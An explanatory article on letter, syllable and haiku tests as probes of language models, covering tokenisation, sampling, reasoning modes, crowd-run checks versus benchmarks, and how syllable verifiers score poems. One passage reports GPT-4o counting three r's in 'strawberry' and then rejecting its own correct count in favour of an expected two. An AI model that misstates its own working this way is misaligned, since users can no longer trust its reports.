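# Haiku, syllable and counting tests as probes of language model reasoning

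## Small writing constraints and how language models process them

A constraint task is a request whose output must meet a simple rule that somebody can check. People have been trying such tasks on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, since those chatbots first reached the public. A favourite is the haiku, a three-line poem which in its English schoolroom form has five, seven and five syllables. (Japanese poets count morae, timing units that do not always coincide with syllables.) This one keeps the rule, at least for speakers who give "strawberry" three syllables and not two:

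> How many R's are
> hiding in a strawberry?
> Count them, one by one.

Other tasks ask directly for the kind of counting that the poem requires. One asks how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The answer is three, but in the summer of 2024 ChatGPT commonly said two. An even simpler task is to count a row of identical symbols, such as seventeen asterisks. The only requirement in these counting tasks is a correct number.

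These tests are appealing because they are easy to write and mark. Marking a test of legal or mathematical skill requires someone who knows law or mathematics, but anyone who can read can count the r's in "strawberry". The prompt takes one line to type, and for letters and symbols a very short program can serve as the verifier, which decides whether an output meets the constraint. Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, adds that such examples are funny, memorable and obviously wrong, and can be told in one sentence. He also observes that nobody who asks the question needs the answer. They want something to talk about, and a wrong answer is more useful for that.

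### From text to tokens

Before a model processes a request, a separate program called the tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It then replaces each token with its number in a fixed list.

The list of tokens could consist of single characters. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, a 2025 text version of a lecture by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, recalls a toy model that used only the 65 characters in a file of Shakespeare. Such a model would receive "strawberry" as ten numbers, with the number for r appearing three times. But a typical token covers about four characters, according to the LessWrong post *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, so a character-by-character model fits only about a quarter as much text into the same number of tokens.

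Most developers therefore use byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with a list of the smallest units, adds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text as a new unit, and repeats until the list is full. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual size at 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Common words get their own entries, while rarer ones are represented by several smaller units. The blog post *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) reports that only 6,015 words from an American English word list came out as single tokens in a tokeniser with 100,256 entries.

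Frequency decides where the cuts fall, and pronunciation plays no part. A University of New Mexico explainer shows GPT-4's tokeniser cutting the French *voudrais* into v, oud and rais, where a speaker has two syllables, vou-drais. English looks tidier, but the same thing happens. *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* prints the tokens that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, receives for "How many R's are in strawberry?", and the first five of them make up the opening line of the haiku above:

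| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllables | How | ma- | -ny | R's | are |
| Tokens | How | many | R | 's | are |

Both rows total five by coincidence, because "Many" has two syllables but is one token, and "R's" has one syllable but is two tokens. A method that counted tokens instead of syllables would get this line right and the next one wrong, because "strawberry" with a leading space is a single token (number 101830) but has three syllables and ten letters.

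Tokenisers split "strawberry" into several tokens when no space precedes it, and the splits differ. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) gives str, aw and berry for GPT-4. Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 still counts two Rs in strawberry* (2025) got st, raw and berry from OpenAI's online tokeniser tool, and suggested that the model answers two because two of the three tokens contain an r. This cannot fully explain the mistake, because GPT-4o receives the word as one token in the running question.

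The number 101830 contains no letters, so a model must have learned whatever it can report about the word's spelling from other text during training. A commenter on the LessWrong post compares this to asking someone aloud how to spell "strawberry". The person doesn't see the letters either, but knows the spelling and how to count. The number doesn't show the word's syllables either. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (Liao and Shi, 2026) measures how poorly token boundaries match syllable boundaries, though how much tokenization contributes to models' errors is still disputed.

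### One token at a time

The model turns each token number into a vector, a long list of numbers, which many layers of computation adjust based on the tokens around it. The model then calculates how likely each entry in the token list is to come next. Barolo gives the example of "The study found that", after which a model might assign 8 per cent to "participants", 6 to "women" and 5 to "men", with the remainder spread over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again for the next.

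A model therefore writes a haiku from left to right and cannot revise it. Once a five-syllable line has reached four syllables, the next word must have one syllable, whether or not a good one exists, and the model must in some form have kept track of the four. By contrast, if the model answers a counting question directly with "There are...", the answer's correctness depends on the single step that produces the number.

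The output also depends on how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same input gives the same output, but the prose is rather dull. Most chatbots instead sample, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. A temperature of τ in effect raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

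Suppose a model gives "two" a probability of 60 per cent and "three", the correct answer, 40 per cent. At a temperature of 1, it answers correctly 40 per cent of the time. This falls to 31 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 45 per cent at 2, while under greedy decoding the model is always wrong. The model's parameters are the same in every case, and a screenshot of one answer records only a single sample.

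A reader named Dave got a wrong count from Google's Gemini in September 2024 and described it in the comments under Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024). Gemini, which showed alternative drafts of its replies at the time, answered two, but one of the drafts had the right number. When he ran the question again, the answer was two in every draft.

### Written working and tools

In a reasoning mode, the model writes intermediate working before it answers. It generates this working token by token, like any other text, and predicts each new token from the text so far, including the working. Once the model has written "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y", each letter has its own token, which may include a hyphen, and the model can attach a running total to it. A user can also ask for such working in the prompt. The LessWrong commenter who made the comparison with spelling aloud reports that gpt-3.5-turbo,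 an old and fairly weak model, counted the r's correctly when its instructions set out the steps. The commenter suggests "self-prompting" as a better name for reasoning models.

A misspelt strawberry shows the difference. In the forum thread *How many rs in strawberrry*, where the extra r makes four, GPT-4o answered three. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini listed all eleven letters, found r in positions 3, 8, 9 and 10, and answered four. But written working is no guarantee. An answer from another model in that thread also went letter by letter, except that it wrote out the ordinary ten-letter spelling and so counted three. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) prints a longer struggle with the same misspelling. The model reaches four, with the right positions, then respells the word with an r missing, considers whether the user made a typo,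 and drifts into the assertion that "strawberries" has two r's. (It has three.)

A language model can work out a correct count and still reject it in favor of a wrong expected answer. In *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"*, a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum, one user told GPT-4o to spell the word out and add one to a counter at each r. The counter reached three. GPT-4o then called three incorrect because the expected number was two, and changed its answer to three only after the user told it to check again.

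A model can avoid most of these problems by running code. Many chatbots have a code interpreter, which runs code the model has written and returns the output to the conversation. Counting a letter takes one short Python expression, and tokenization doesn't affect the count because Python works on characters. Another user in the bug-report thread asked ChatGPT to write and run such a program to count the r's in the made-up word "strrawberries" and got the correct answer, four. Counting syllables in a haiku is harder because Python has no built-in function for it. The code needs a pronouncing dictionary and a way to estimate the syllables in words the dictionary lacks.

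A correct count from a code interpreter is evidence that the system can choose a suitable tool and write working code. This differs from counting correctly without tools, and the user may not know which the system did. Since GPT-5, ChatGPT has also used a router that decides, without notifying the user, whether a question goes to a reasoning model.

### From haiku to strawberries

One commenter on *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* traces his worry about tokens and verse to 2019 and the poetry of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, let anyone try such tasks. On 9 December the computer scientist Tom Goldstein shared some conversations on Twitter (tomgoldsteincs, 2022) and invited readers to think about the tokeniser. ChatGPT nearly always failed at one task that the tokeniser ought to make impossible, but managed another such task.

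In the replies, tomgoldsteincs argued that the model can't know how many syllables a line contains, because the tokens carry no information about how a word sounds or how many syllables it has, and that therefore "it can't write haikus". A little further down, he conceded that this model "seems to sometimes figure it out", which seriously weakens his argument. The tokeniser leaves this information out of the input, but a model may still pick it up from training text that discusses pronunciation. How well it does so is an open question.

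Later that month the linguistics blog Language Log ran a guest post, Benzon (2022), *ChatGPT writes Haiku*, with a poem about Margaret Masterman, a pioneer of computational linguistics who had worked on computer haiku. ChatGPT wrote "The linguist's mind at work / Masterman's haiku creation / A poetic masterpiece". A reader, Philip Taylor, counted six, eight and seven syllables. Another reader had obtained ChatGPT's commentary on the poem, which described it as 5-7-5, and this bothered Taylor more than the poem did.

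Other readers also tested ChatGPT. Rob Grayson asked for blank verse with ten syllables per line, then for a syllable count at the end of each line, but the numbers it added did not match the lines. Kenny Easwaran asked for long one-syllable words and got "strengthening". When someone remarked that nobody had mentioned how bad the haiku was as poetry, Taylor replied that most people past a certain age can count syllables but few can write a haiku of any merit, which may explain why the syllables got the attention.

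Users of OpenAI's forum made the same complaint in a thread called *GPT-3 can't count syllables*, where a newcomer proposed giving the model a dictionary with a number for each word.

The strawberry question is harder to trace to a first asker. It was circulating by 19 June 2024, when w_c_online (2024) said in a reply to the bug report that adding one line to the prompt corrected the answer. A Mastodon post that spread widely in August showed ChatGPT agreeing that "straw" has one r and "berry" two, and that this makes three, but still answering that the combined word has two. By the end of that month, TechCrunch and Inc. had covered the question, and the press enjoyed the connection to an OpenAI project code-named Strawberry. Language Log readers ran their own trials. One found that ChatGPT answered correctly for "raspberry" and "loganberry". Another got GPT-3.5 to raise its answer from one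 to seven, one r at a time.

Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, calls miscounting the r's in "strawberry" the internet's canonical AI failure of 2024. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the leading models answered the original question correctly, perhaps because they had been trained on it, but still failed on slight variations. A month later, Dataconomy reported that GPT-5.2 was again answering two. Both reports can be true, since a model's sampled answers can vary between runs. In June 2026, Yank-Jacobs found Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, claiming that there are P's in "Google".

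### Capability, reliability and construct validity

Grayson concluded from his exchange that ChatGPT had no ability to count syllables. Another reader went further and wrote that it "doesn't think or reason". Claims like these conflate things that a tester has to distinguish.

A model's capability is what it can do under favourable conditions. The gpt-3.5-turbo transcript, with its careful instructions, is some evidence that the model can count letters, though a single success could also be due to chance.

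Reliability is how often a model succeeds when repeating the same kind of task under stated conditions. Dave's drafts suggest that Gemini was unreliable on the strawberry question in September 2024, but there are too few of them to estimate its success rate.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A model that says "strawberry" has two r's may reason badly, but it may also reason well and never have learned how token 101830, which represents the word, is spelled.

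## Crowd-run checks compared with systematic evaluation

A crowd-run check is an informal test that many people try on their own and share without a common protocol, such as asking a chatbot to count the r's in "strawberry" and posting the answer. Researchers interested in the same skill would instead build a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the reference answer.

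The strawberry question can be analyzed in the same way. The task is a single question, and the metric is the reader's own count. The person posting the screenshot defines the phenomenon, which may be counting or intelligence in general.

| | Typical crowd-run check | Benchmark done well |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | One question, often picked because it has already caught a model out | A sample that represents the whole skill |
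| Number of runs | Usually one per person, with an unknown total | Fixed in advance, and all of them count |
| Recorded settings | Often only the chatbot's name | Model version, date, prompt, temperature, reasoning mode, tools |
| Scoring | The reader's eye | A tested verifier or trained raters |
| Human baseline | An assumption that anyone could do it | People attempt the same tasks |
| Reporting | The most striking answer | A success rate with its uncertainty |

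Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly all the benchmarks they reviewed, so the last column is an aim that few reach.

### The successes nobody posts

Suppose a model miscounts the r's in a word 2 per cent of the time and 100 people each ask it once. The chance that all 100 get a correct answer is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent, so there is about an 87 per cent chance that at least one person gets a wrong answer they could post. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the model fails equally often for everyone. With 1,000 people, a failure is practically certain.

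On average, two of the 100 people see a wrong answer and 98 see a right one. The two are more likely to post a screenshot, because hardly anyone shares a correct count and, as Sarkar remarked, a wrong answer makes better conversation.

A much worse model, which fails 60 per cent of the time, will also almost certainly produce a failure for somebody to post. A single failure in circulation is therefore only about 1.15 times as likely with the bad model as with the good one (100 per cent against 87). A genuine screenshot shows that the failure is possible, but is almost no help in estimating how common it is.

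One person who keeps retrying can produce the same selection effect alone. At a failure rate of 2 per cent, 35 attempts give a slightly better than even chance of at least one wrong answer, and a screenshot of that answer doesn't show the other attempts. Selection can also make a model look better than it is. If a model writes a correct haiku only one time in fifty, at least one of a hundred people who ask for a haiku will probably get a correct one.

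Crowd-run checks can't establish how often a model passes or fails, because nobody records how many people tried them and what result each person got. The same is true of other popular checks, such as asking whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, or requesting a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle.

### How people vibe-test

Crowd-run checks are a form of vibe-testing, in which people judge a model using their own prompts and criteria. Professionals do this too. In interviews for *More than Marketing?* (2024), practitioners wanted human evaluation alongside benchmarks, and one valued the "vibes-based" kind because a new type of model does not make it obsolete. Benchmarks become outdated faster because models soon score too highly on them for the scores to distinguish one model from another.

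Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) began *From Feelings to Metrics*, their study of vibe-testing, with a survey of 51 volunteers recruited through posts on X, Reddit and similar sites. The volunteers were not typical users, since 94 per cent described themselves as AI experts or technical people and 92 per cent used AI tools every day. The survey, titled "Vibe-Testing AI Systems", defined the term broadly enough to include people who do it without meaning to, and 82 per cent of the volunteers said they had vibe-tested a model. That figure is a little lower than one might expect from such a broad definition and such keen volunteers.

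Another 86 per cent figure has been cited more widely than it should be. It is the share of respondents who had found that a model felt significantly better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested. The question asked whether this had *ever* happened, so one such experience was enough for a yes. When respondents rated how closely their impressions matched published results on a scale from 1 to 7, half chose 5 or 6 and only 23 per cent chose a number below the midpoint. Most of them seem to find benchmarks roughly right but remember some exceptions.

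The answers about method are more useful for judging crowd-run checks. About 73 per cent of respondents typically tried tasks from their own work, and 65 per cent compared the outputs of different models. Only 39 per cent typically ran the same prompt again to see whether the answer was stable. Half improvised their prompts each time, while 10 per cent kept a consistent set. Another 18 per cent had a "golden prompt", a favourite test they always use to assess a new model. Someone who improvises a prompt and runs it once cannot tell whether a poor answer reflects the model's ability or chance, and has no baseline for comparing later models.

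Itzhak and colleagues collected 40 public comparisons of models: 20 YouTube reviews, 10 Reddit threads, and 10 blog posts or news articles. Each had to name a model, describe at least one concrete test and give a qualitative judgment. Two language models, which the researchers had chosen by vibe-testing, extracted the individual tests, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They chose the 40 sources for variety, so the collection shows what kinds of test people run but not how common each kind is.

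They drew a two-part definition from the survey and the reports. A vibe-tester adapts both the input (what to ask and how to frame it) and the criteria for judging the output. The input includes things like the type of task, how much the prompt leaves unsaid, and how tightly it constrains the answer. Correctness is one criterion for the output, along with clarity, tone, fit with the user's work, and even how human the model seems.

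The strawberry question is an unusual vibe-test because people word it differently but all agree that the answer is three. Strangers could therefore pool their results into a success rate, if they recorded both failures and successes. They could not do this with judgments about which model feels friendlier.

### When personal prompts change the winner

Itzhak and colleagues tested whether personal prompts and personal criteria matter, using 100 problems from each of two sets of short programming exercises, MBPP+ and HumanEval+. They invented four users: a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. Each problem appeared in its original wording, in versions a language model had rewritten for a particular user, and in control versions with neutral changes, such as an added "Perform the following task:".

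One original problem is to write a Python function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. In the beginner's version, a student on a statistics course requests the same function as readable code to paste into a notebook, with a plain explanation before each block and some small experiments to try afterwards.

Two models answered each prompt once. If only one answer passed the exercise's tests, it won. Otherwise, language model judges compared the two answers from the user's point of view on seven qualities, including clarity and tone. The researchers weighted those qualities according to the user's preferences. The judges saw each pair in both orders, because an answer's position can affect a judge's choice.

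One comparison was between GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, and GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model with publicly downloadable weights. For the beginner, GPT-5.1's win rate on the MBPP+ problems was 0.03 with the original prompts and 0.77 with the personalised ones. It was 0.06 with the control versions, so rewording alone did not cause the reversal. For the advanced developer, GPT-5.1's win rate fell from 0.91 with the original prompts to 0.58 with the personalised ones.

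The researchers read some of the answers and found a likely reason. GPT-5.1 tends to give a short solution unless the prompt asks for more, whereas GPT-OSS-20B explains at length, like a tutor. A judge imagining a beginner therefore prefers GPT-OSS-20B's answers, but not when the beginner's prompt asks both models to explain.

Nearly all of these comparisons were between two working programs. When the researchers counted a problem as a tie if both models solved it, 94 per cent of the beginner's comparisons were ties on the original prompts and 86 per cent on the personalised ones. The reversal reflects which correct answer the judges preferred. Counting letters leaves less room for such disagreement, because a friendly, well-organised answer with the wrong count is still wrong.

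The judging is the weak point, because two of the three judges, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, also competed in the match. GPT-5.1 also wrote the personalised prompts. When only the votes of the third judge, Qwen3-14B, were counted, GPT-5.1's win rate with the beginner's prompts was still 0.72. But in a further check, where a different model rewrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 did not judge, the rate rose from 0.04 to only 0.40, a large increase but not a reversal. Itzhak and colleagues suspect that the missing judge explains the difference. It can't fully explain it, because the 0.72 also excluded GPT-5.1's votes. The new wording may have mattered, or GPT-OSS-20B's votes on its own answers.

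The human study was too small to settle this and did not include this match. Six graduate students rated answers from two other pairs of models. On the original prompts, they agreed with the language-model judges 89 per cent of the time. On the personalised prompts, where the reversal happens, agreement fell to 50 per cent. The students agreed with one another only 40 per cent of the time on these prompts, which is no better than chance after adjusting for how often each rater picked each answer. Several students said they had skimmed the longer responses. The sample included only eight personalised comparisons, and Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

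The experiment is good evidence that the judges' preferences depend on how a user frames the request, but much weaker evidence that real beginners would switch from one model to the other.

### An informal test with its samples attached

An informal test can include a rationale, not just a screenshot. *LLM Challenge*, a page by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, asks models for a sentence made only of words that appear in no translation of the Bible. Kirill Igumenshchev had proposed the challenge after four leading models of 2024 failed it. He thought it a good test of reasoning because there is a trick. A solver can think of things that came too late for any translator to mention, such as microprocessors, without having memorised the Bible.

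Gwern's page gives the exact prompt, which also instructs the model to explain its choice of every word. According to a footnote, if the user asked about only the doubtful words, the model could infer which ones were wrong and change its explanation to suit. The page then lists dozens of sentences as valid, questionable or bad. The valid ones include "Koalas metabolize eucalyptus", from a Gemini model, and the bad ones include "Quantum cryptography flummoxes archaic supercomputers".

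A reader can learn much more from this than from a score. Some models argued that "mining" was acceptable because they meant cryptocurrency mining, but it is still the same word. They did so more often in longer sessions, perhaps because they had used up the easy answers. Others strung nouns together ungrammatically ("Webcam Bluetooth WiFi Linux microprocessor"), which is understandable because the rule bans "the" and "because". Most kept returning to technology and brand names, and overlooked foods, sports and fictional places.

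The samples also led Gwern to doubt the test's construct validity. GPT-4.5, which has no reasoning mode by default, handled the task much more easily than o3, a strong reasoning model of its time. Gwern suggests that the task may depend mainly on how readily a model can recall suitable words, with a little reasoning to filter them. Later reasoning models also did well, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter. Still, Gwern's objection to Igumenshchev's reading is sensible, and a pass-or-fail result would not have prompted it.

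Gwern's page publishes its samples, so anyone can check the scoring, which most benchmark papers don't allow. Gwern judged the sentences alone, and some of the ratings are inconsistent. "Telescopes photograph asteroids" is rated valid, but "Telescopes photograph galaxies" is rated questionable, even though "Galaxies recycle hydrogen" is valid. Invented words are also treated unevenly. A nonsense sentence from o3-pro counts as valid, but nonsense from GPT-5 Pro counts as bad.

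Gwern's examples can't be used to calculate a success rate, because Gwern does not report how many sentences each model wrote, and the sessions involved varying amounts of prompting and correction. The settings also differed, as Gwern acknowledges. For example, o3 could search the web, and Gwern couldn't tell which version of GPT-5 had produced one of the bad sentences. Claude 4 Opus often revised mistaken answers in its visible output. Gwern kept those drafts, so this model's errors look more frequent than those of models whose working is hidden.

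There is no human baseline either, though Gwern suspects that people would also run out of ideas. The phrase "any translation" makes the rule impossible to check completely, since somebody could always publish a new translation that mentions podcasts. Gwern notes that naming one translation would make the task easier. A short program could then mark the answers.

### Faults of formal benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how well published benchmarks measure what their authors say they measure. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers, most of them from 2018 to 2024, from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, looking for benchmarks of language models. The search found 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cut the list to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445.

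Only 16.0 per cent of the 445 benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of their kind, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 72 to 88 per cent, and a rival that gets 84 right is not clearly better. If a leaderboard omits these intervals, readers may treat the four-point gap as a real difference. Even so, a benchmark is more informative than a collection of screenshots because it counts both successes and failures.

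Researchers often choose benchmark questions no more carefully than people choose them for crowd-run checks. In 12.3 per cent of the benchmarks, researchers relied entirely on convenience sampling, meaning they used whatever questions were easy to obtain, and in another 27.0 per cent they did so in part. In 38.2 per cent, they reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to how it handles large, awkward numbers. Reuse also raises the risk of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

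Scoring can also introduce errors. Exact matching was the most common method, and 81.3 per cent of the benchmarks used it at least in part. It suits questions with a single short answer, provided the model writes the answer in the expected form. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a particular format, such as JSON, a standard layout for structured data. A model may then lose marks for a correct answer in the wrong layout. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately or letting the model try again.

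Only 32.4 per cent of the papers compared models with people. The rest, like most posted screenshots, don't show how well a person would do.

Of the papers, 78.2 per cent defined the phenomenon they tested, but nearly half of those definitions covered something that researchers define in conflicting ways or have no clear definition for. Just over half the papers (53.4 per cent) offered any evidence of construct validity. Bean and colleagues call GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics questions, but note that contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more wary of treating a GSM8K score as a measure of general logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. People make a similar inference on much thinner evidence when they conclude that a model cannot reason because it miscounted the letters in "strawberry".

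The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference, and one reviewer did the main reading of each paper. When a second reviewer went over 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The individual percentages are therefore approximate, but it is hard to imagine an error large enough to make the figure for statistical testing acceptable.

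### Do reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings to test labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge". If "reasoning" benchmarks measure something distinct, a model's rank on one should predict its rank on another better than it predicts its rank on a "knowledge" benchmark. Often, however, the rankings matched about as well across the two labels as within them.

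In an analysis of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to rank models similarly, and this effect was about twice as strong as that of measuring the same concept. Benchmark scores therefore seem to depend partly on how well a model handles multiple choice, or how highly a language-model judge rates its style.

A benchmark's label can be misleading, as in the case of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. A typical item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ's accuracy score resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

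These correlations undermine the use of a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark as evidence of reasoning in particular. They do not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing. A generally stronger model may be better at both, which would make the rankings similar even if the tests measured different abilities, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for this.

Their own data also had a familiar scoring problem. On four benchmarks that required a free-form answer to match a stored label exactly, their rankings correlated poorly with those of an earlier project, HELM, apparently because different prompts led models to format their answers differently. They dropped these four benchmarks from the main analysis.

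### Missing settings

Formal studies often omit the settings they used, although recording these should be their clearest advantage over screenshots. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, education and other fields, and obtained the full text of 4,766. Only 18.4 per cent of the full texts gave the date of the test. Among papers on models capable of reasoning, 21.2 per cent stated whether the reasoning mode was on, and 5.6 per cent of those on models capable of using tools stated whether the models had any. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.18 per cent) reported every applicable setting.

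A language model extracted these details, so some papers will be in the wrong column. A result can also be correct even if the paper omits a setting. But if a paper reports that a model failed a counting task and doesn't mention reasoning mode or tools, its readers know about as much about how the model was run as someone looking at a screenshot. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5 per cent of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models as a class, although the studies tested only particular models.

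Scores published outside academic papers are no better documented. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 reported results on 635 benchmarks, from sources including leaderboards and developers' own reports. Of these entries, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was no other party's result to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases.

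Selection can also affect systematic evaluation when developers choose which benchmarks to publish. Reuel and colleagues note that developers report an inconsistent set of evaluations. If a company runs twenty benchmarks and publishes only the twelve most flattering results, each published score counts every question in its benchmark, but readers don't see the other eight scores.

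## How syllable and haiku tests are scored, and what models achieve

A request for a haiku can test three skills: counting the syllables in a given text, writing a text with a set number of syllables, and checking a text the model has just written. Testers often treat a failure at one of these as a failure at all three.

In the comments under Benzon's post, Rob Grayson pointed to the wrong syllable counts beside ChatGPT's own verses and concluded that it could not count the syllables in any text. He may well have been right about the 2022 version of ChatGPT, but nobody in the thread reported asking it to count the syllables in someone else's text.

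Counting and writing make different demands. A model that counts must deal with every word in the text, including awkward ones such as "fire". A model that writes can avoid those words, and it can also fall back on stock lines. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, had 16 models write over 1.1 million poems in 15 forms, and found that haiku shared more of their vocabulary with one another than poems in any other form. When asked for a haiku about incarceration, a model from one developer began "Cold stone walls confine" and a model from another began "Cold steel walls confine". Counted by hand, both poems are correct 5-7-5 haiku, although one comes from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. It may have counted, or it may have seen many similar five-syllable lines in training. (Matthews and Hamilton did not measure how many of their haiku keep the form.)

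Writing a sentence to an exact length requires planning. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* (2023) includes requests for a sentence of exactly five words or syllables. Its benchmark also fixes how the text begins and ends, so a model has to leave exactly enough room for the ending.

The amount of text also matters. Liao and Shi ask models to count the syllables in a single word, whereas other tests use whole sentences, where a mistake in any word can make the total wrong.

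### When the right count is disputed

The number of syllables in a word, unlike the number of letters, can depend on the speaker. "Fire" has one syllable for some speakers and two for others, and "every" has two or three, so the line "Every fire dies down" can have five, six or seven syllables. A marker who allows only one pronunciation may reject a line that sounds right to its author, while one who allows them all would have to accept this example as either a five-syllable or a seven-syllable line.

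Dialect adds to the problem. Many British speakers give "medicine" two syllables, while Americans usually give it three. Suvarna, Khandelwal and Peng (2024) acknowledge that *PhonologyBench*, their benchmark of models' knowledge of pronunciation, covers only American English. Its answer key gives 16 syllables for "She meets him randomly in the woods at his family's cabin", which requires three in "family's". Anyone who says "fam-ly's" will count 15, which the benchmark marks as an error.

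Japanese haiku add a further complication because poets count morae rather than syllables. A long vowel has two morae but belongs to one syllable. *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues, 2026) includes a haiku by GPT-5 with the middle line *zōri no ato ni*, "in the footprints of zori" (sandals). The line has seven morae (zo-o-ri-no-a-to-ni) but only six syllables, so a program that counted syllables would wrongly reject it.

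Translation does not preserve the 5-7-5 pattern either. Benzon's post includes a haiku by Matsuo Bashō about octopus pots, which has 5-7-5 morae in Japanese. The English version beside it has four syllables in every line. Even in Japanese, some haiku are irregular, so Oddi and colleagues had to sort the 37,158 poems in their collection into regular and irregular ones before using them as examples.

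Many poets who write haiku in English don't aim for 5-7-5. In the essay *a late night misadventure with ai haiku*, a haiku writer asks Gemini for a spring poem with just one season word and one equivalent of a cutting word, the pause or turn that divides a Japanese haiku. The request sets no syllable count. Gemini's poem refers to spring three times, which leads the writer to complain that Gemini can't count. A 5-7-5 verifier would have missed the extra season references and failed the poem because its last line, "Warm breeze arrives", has four syllables.

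The word "syllable" can mean different things in poetry and in ordinary speech. *Who Can Scan a Verse?* (Calegario and Valença, 2026) gives the Portuguese line "Teus formosos quinze anos", which has eight syllables when each word is counted separately. In verse, the end of *quinze* merges with the start of *anos*, which leaves seven. Portuguese poets also stop counting at the last stressed syllable, so they call it a six-syllable line. If a prompt only asks how many syllables the line has, all three answers are defensible.

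### How a verifier counts syllables

Many English verifiers start with the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, Carnegie Mellon University's free list of North American pronunciations for more than 100,000 words. Each entry lists a word's sounds and marks every vowel with a digit for its stress, so a program can count syllables by counting digits. The entry for "strawberry", S T R AO1 B EH2 R IY0, has three. "Fire" has two entries, one with one syllable and one with two, so if a program reads only the first entry, its count depends on the order in which they are listed.

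Matthews and Hamilton used this dictionary to find rhymes, and mention its limited vocabulary as a weakness. It lacks many names and new words, as well as words that models make up. In their collection, models from the Qwen family used "unrelentless" in 20 poems. GPT-OSS sometimes put dashes inside words, as in "fle-eting" and "ech-oes", and the software that prepared the poems for analysis turned these into fragments such as "eting" and "oes".

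Li, Jiang and Li (2026) check haiku in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* by looking words up in the CMU dictionary and using rules to estimate the syllables of words it doesn't contain. A typical rule counts each group of neighbouring vowel letters as one syllable and ignores a silent e at the end. This works for "moon" and "stone", but it gives "lion" one syllable instead of two, and "lonely" three instead of two because its silent e is not at the end.

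Another option is to convert spelling into sounds with pronunciation software and count the vowel sounds. The library that Suvarna and colleagues used looks up each word in a dictionary and uses a neural network to guess the pronunciation of words that aren't there. *HaikuS2S* (Sharma, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) used the same general method for a system that answers spoken questions with spoken haiku.

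Verifiers can also misidentify what they are supposed to count. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes an audit of 30 verifiers for writing rules, in which 5,733 of the 55,962 reported failures (10.2 per cent) were disputed. A common cause was that a model had added a note to its answer and the verifier had marked the note as well. In other cases, a verifier had mistaken full stops in code for the ends of sentences. Ten verifiers had no disputed results, so the problem was concentrated in certain rules. A haiku verifier could easily mark added text too, for example by treating "Here is your haiku:" as the first line of the poem.

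### What a small error rate does to a score

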